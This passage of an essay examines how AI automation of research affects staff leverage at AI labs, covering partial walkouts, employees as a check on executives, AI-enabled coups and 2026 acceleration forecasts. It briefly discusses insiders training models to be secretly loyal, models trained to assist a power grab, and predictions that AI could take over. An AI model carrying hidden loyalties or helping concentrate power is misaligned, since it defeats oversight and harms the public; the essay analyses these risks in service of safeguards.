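If everyone resigns, the losses double. The lab loses all its output if AI cannot take over the work, and 75%, 25% or 5% of it if AI can. The lab would therefore meet Cotra's definition of full automation once AI did a little more than three quarters of the work.

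Real labs fall between the two columns, where partial walkouts lose leverage sooner than total ones. Suppose a lab has 600 researchers and AI does 75% of the work. AI could also take over half of what the researchers do, but not the rest. If 300 researchers leave, the other 300 can hand their routine tasks to AI and do the steps that only people can do. The lab loses 12.5% of its output, the same as if AI could do everything. If all 600 leave, nobody can do those steps and the lab finishes nothing.

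Anthropic probably resembled this mixed case in late 2026, when Claude was involved in nearly all the work but wasn't fully responsible for any of it. If nearly all the research staff had resigned, it would still have been a disaster for the company. Losing a third of them would probably have hurt less than in 2023, as long as those who stayed could take over the leavers' share of directing the work.

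### Staff as a check on those in control

One prediction is that labs will need so few people that staff lose their veto. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this some support. It said that the company was handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that the trend led toward a system able to design its own successor without people, but that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

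*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that replacing people with AI would remove an old check on power. Anyone who wants to seize control of a country has always needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and those people can refuse. A leader with AI systems that can do their jobs no longer needs their agreement. The same reasoning applies inside an AI company, where a chief executive who wanted to misuse a powerful model would today have to rely on researchers and engineers, some of whom might resign, object or tell outsiders. If AI did their work, he could keep the most capable systems to himself and a few allies. Davidson and colleagues also warn that insiders could train models to be secretly loyal to them, which is easier to hide when few employees see the training.

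The argument depends on how staff would use their veto. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used it against the board and in support of Altman. Employees who admire their leader, or who have most of their savings in the company's shares, may not resist that leader at all. Automation would strengthen whoever has legal control of a lab, which in 2023 would have helped board members Toner and McCauley.

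Still, losing the staff's veto would be dangerous even if employees have used it badly. A board can dismiss a chief executive for wrongdoing, but it usually needs employees to tell it what has happened. OpenAI's 2023 directors relied on Murati's screenshots. A company run by a dozen people and many AI systems would have fewer potential witnesses, and the chief executive would probably have chosen all of them.

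To provide other checks, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to set rules against misuse of their systems, audit models for hidden loyalties and give several independent parties access to the most capable ones. A model that refused to help with a power grab could partly replace the soldier or engineer who refuses. But whoever trains the model can also train it to comply, so outsiders would need to be able to inspect the training.

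### When a few people direct the work

The opposite prediction is that some employees will become harder to replace for a time. In the example, a project needs 75 units of human work when AI does 25% of it, but only 5 units when AI does 95%. With enough computing power, the same 600 people could then finish 15 times as many projects. Or the lab could keep its output steady with 40 people. If AI can't do what those 40 do, 20 resignations would halve the lab's output, which would have taken 300 resignations before.

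A group of 20 can agree on a demand much more easily than a group of 300. Members of the smaller group probably know one another, and each can see that her decision matters, which was not true of the six-hundredth person to sign the November 2023 letter. But a company can satisfy 20 people privately, as labs already do with their most sought-after researchers. And a chief executive who needs only 40 people can choose those who share his views, so they could have enormous leverage but little wish to use it against him.

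Employees who don't direct the models would lose leverage early. The 2023 letter was powerful because nearly the whole company signed it, including many people who were not researchers. Engineers who mainly wrote code may already be easier to do without, and they would need the support of colleagues who direct the models.

Two things could shorten how long those few people remain so valuable. Models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments, and a newcomer can learn much of what a departing researcher knew from the lab's AI agents, which can read its code, chat messages and records of past experiments. But models' ability to choose good problems may improve more slowly than anything Jaffe and Sherburn measured. The labs were still adding researchers rapidly in 2026, which suggests they did not yet expect to manage without them.

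### Waiting for an emergency

Some employees may plan to keep working for now and use their leverage only if their company is about to do something catastrophic. This plan works only if they are still hard to replace at that point, and forecasts suggest they have little time. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's own automation figures, expects Claude to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

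Such extrapolations can easily be wrong, because they depend on progress on measurable tasks carrying over to the parts of research that are hard to measure, and several use the same few months of data from one company. But METR looked for bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and found no obvious ones. According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had not expected so much acceleration either.

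An emergency may also be hard to recognize. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes this as capabilities advancing twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation. On 6 November 2026 she judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An employee who had privately decided to act when the threshold was met would have had to act that month, and no mass resignation followed.

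People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to slow down now. Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI director, predicted in November that AI systems might be able to take over within six to twelve months (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*). He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Many of the employees who signed the petition on pacing that summer wanted only to be able to slow down later.

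There are good reasons to wait. A threat to resign over a danger that most colleagues can't yet see will attract few signatures, and the organizers could lose their jobs if it fails. A visible disaster might persuade hundreds of people in a day. Suppose employees have a 30% chance of winning a binding safety rule now, and the rule has a 50% chance of holding in an emergency. Acting now then protects them in 15% of emergencies. Suppose also that if they wait, they have a 50% chance of recognizing the emergency in time. If their threat would still work 40% of the time, waiting protects them in 20% of emergencies, which is better than acting now. If automation has cut the threat's chance of working to 20%, waiting protects them in only 10%.

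These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an employee who waits is betting that her colleagues' willingness to act will grow faster than her leverage fades. The bet is worst for engineers whose tasks AI can already do, and better for the few who direct the models.

Employees could reduce the risk by agreeing beforehand on what would make them stop work, such as a release that the company's safety committee had opposed. That would save time in a crisis but would not make them harder to replace. They could also use their present leverage to obtain rights that don't depend on it, including a safety committee that management can't dismiss and access for independent evaluators.

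A company could break its promises once it no longer needed its staff, so someone other than the staff must be able to enforce them. California's attorney general, for example, can hold OpenAI to its agreement on the safety committee without the help of the company's researchers.
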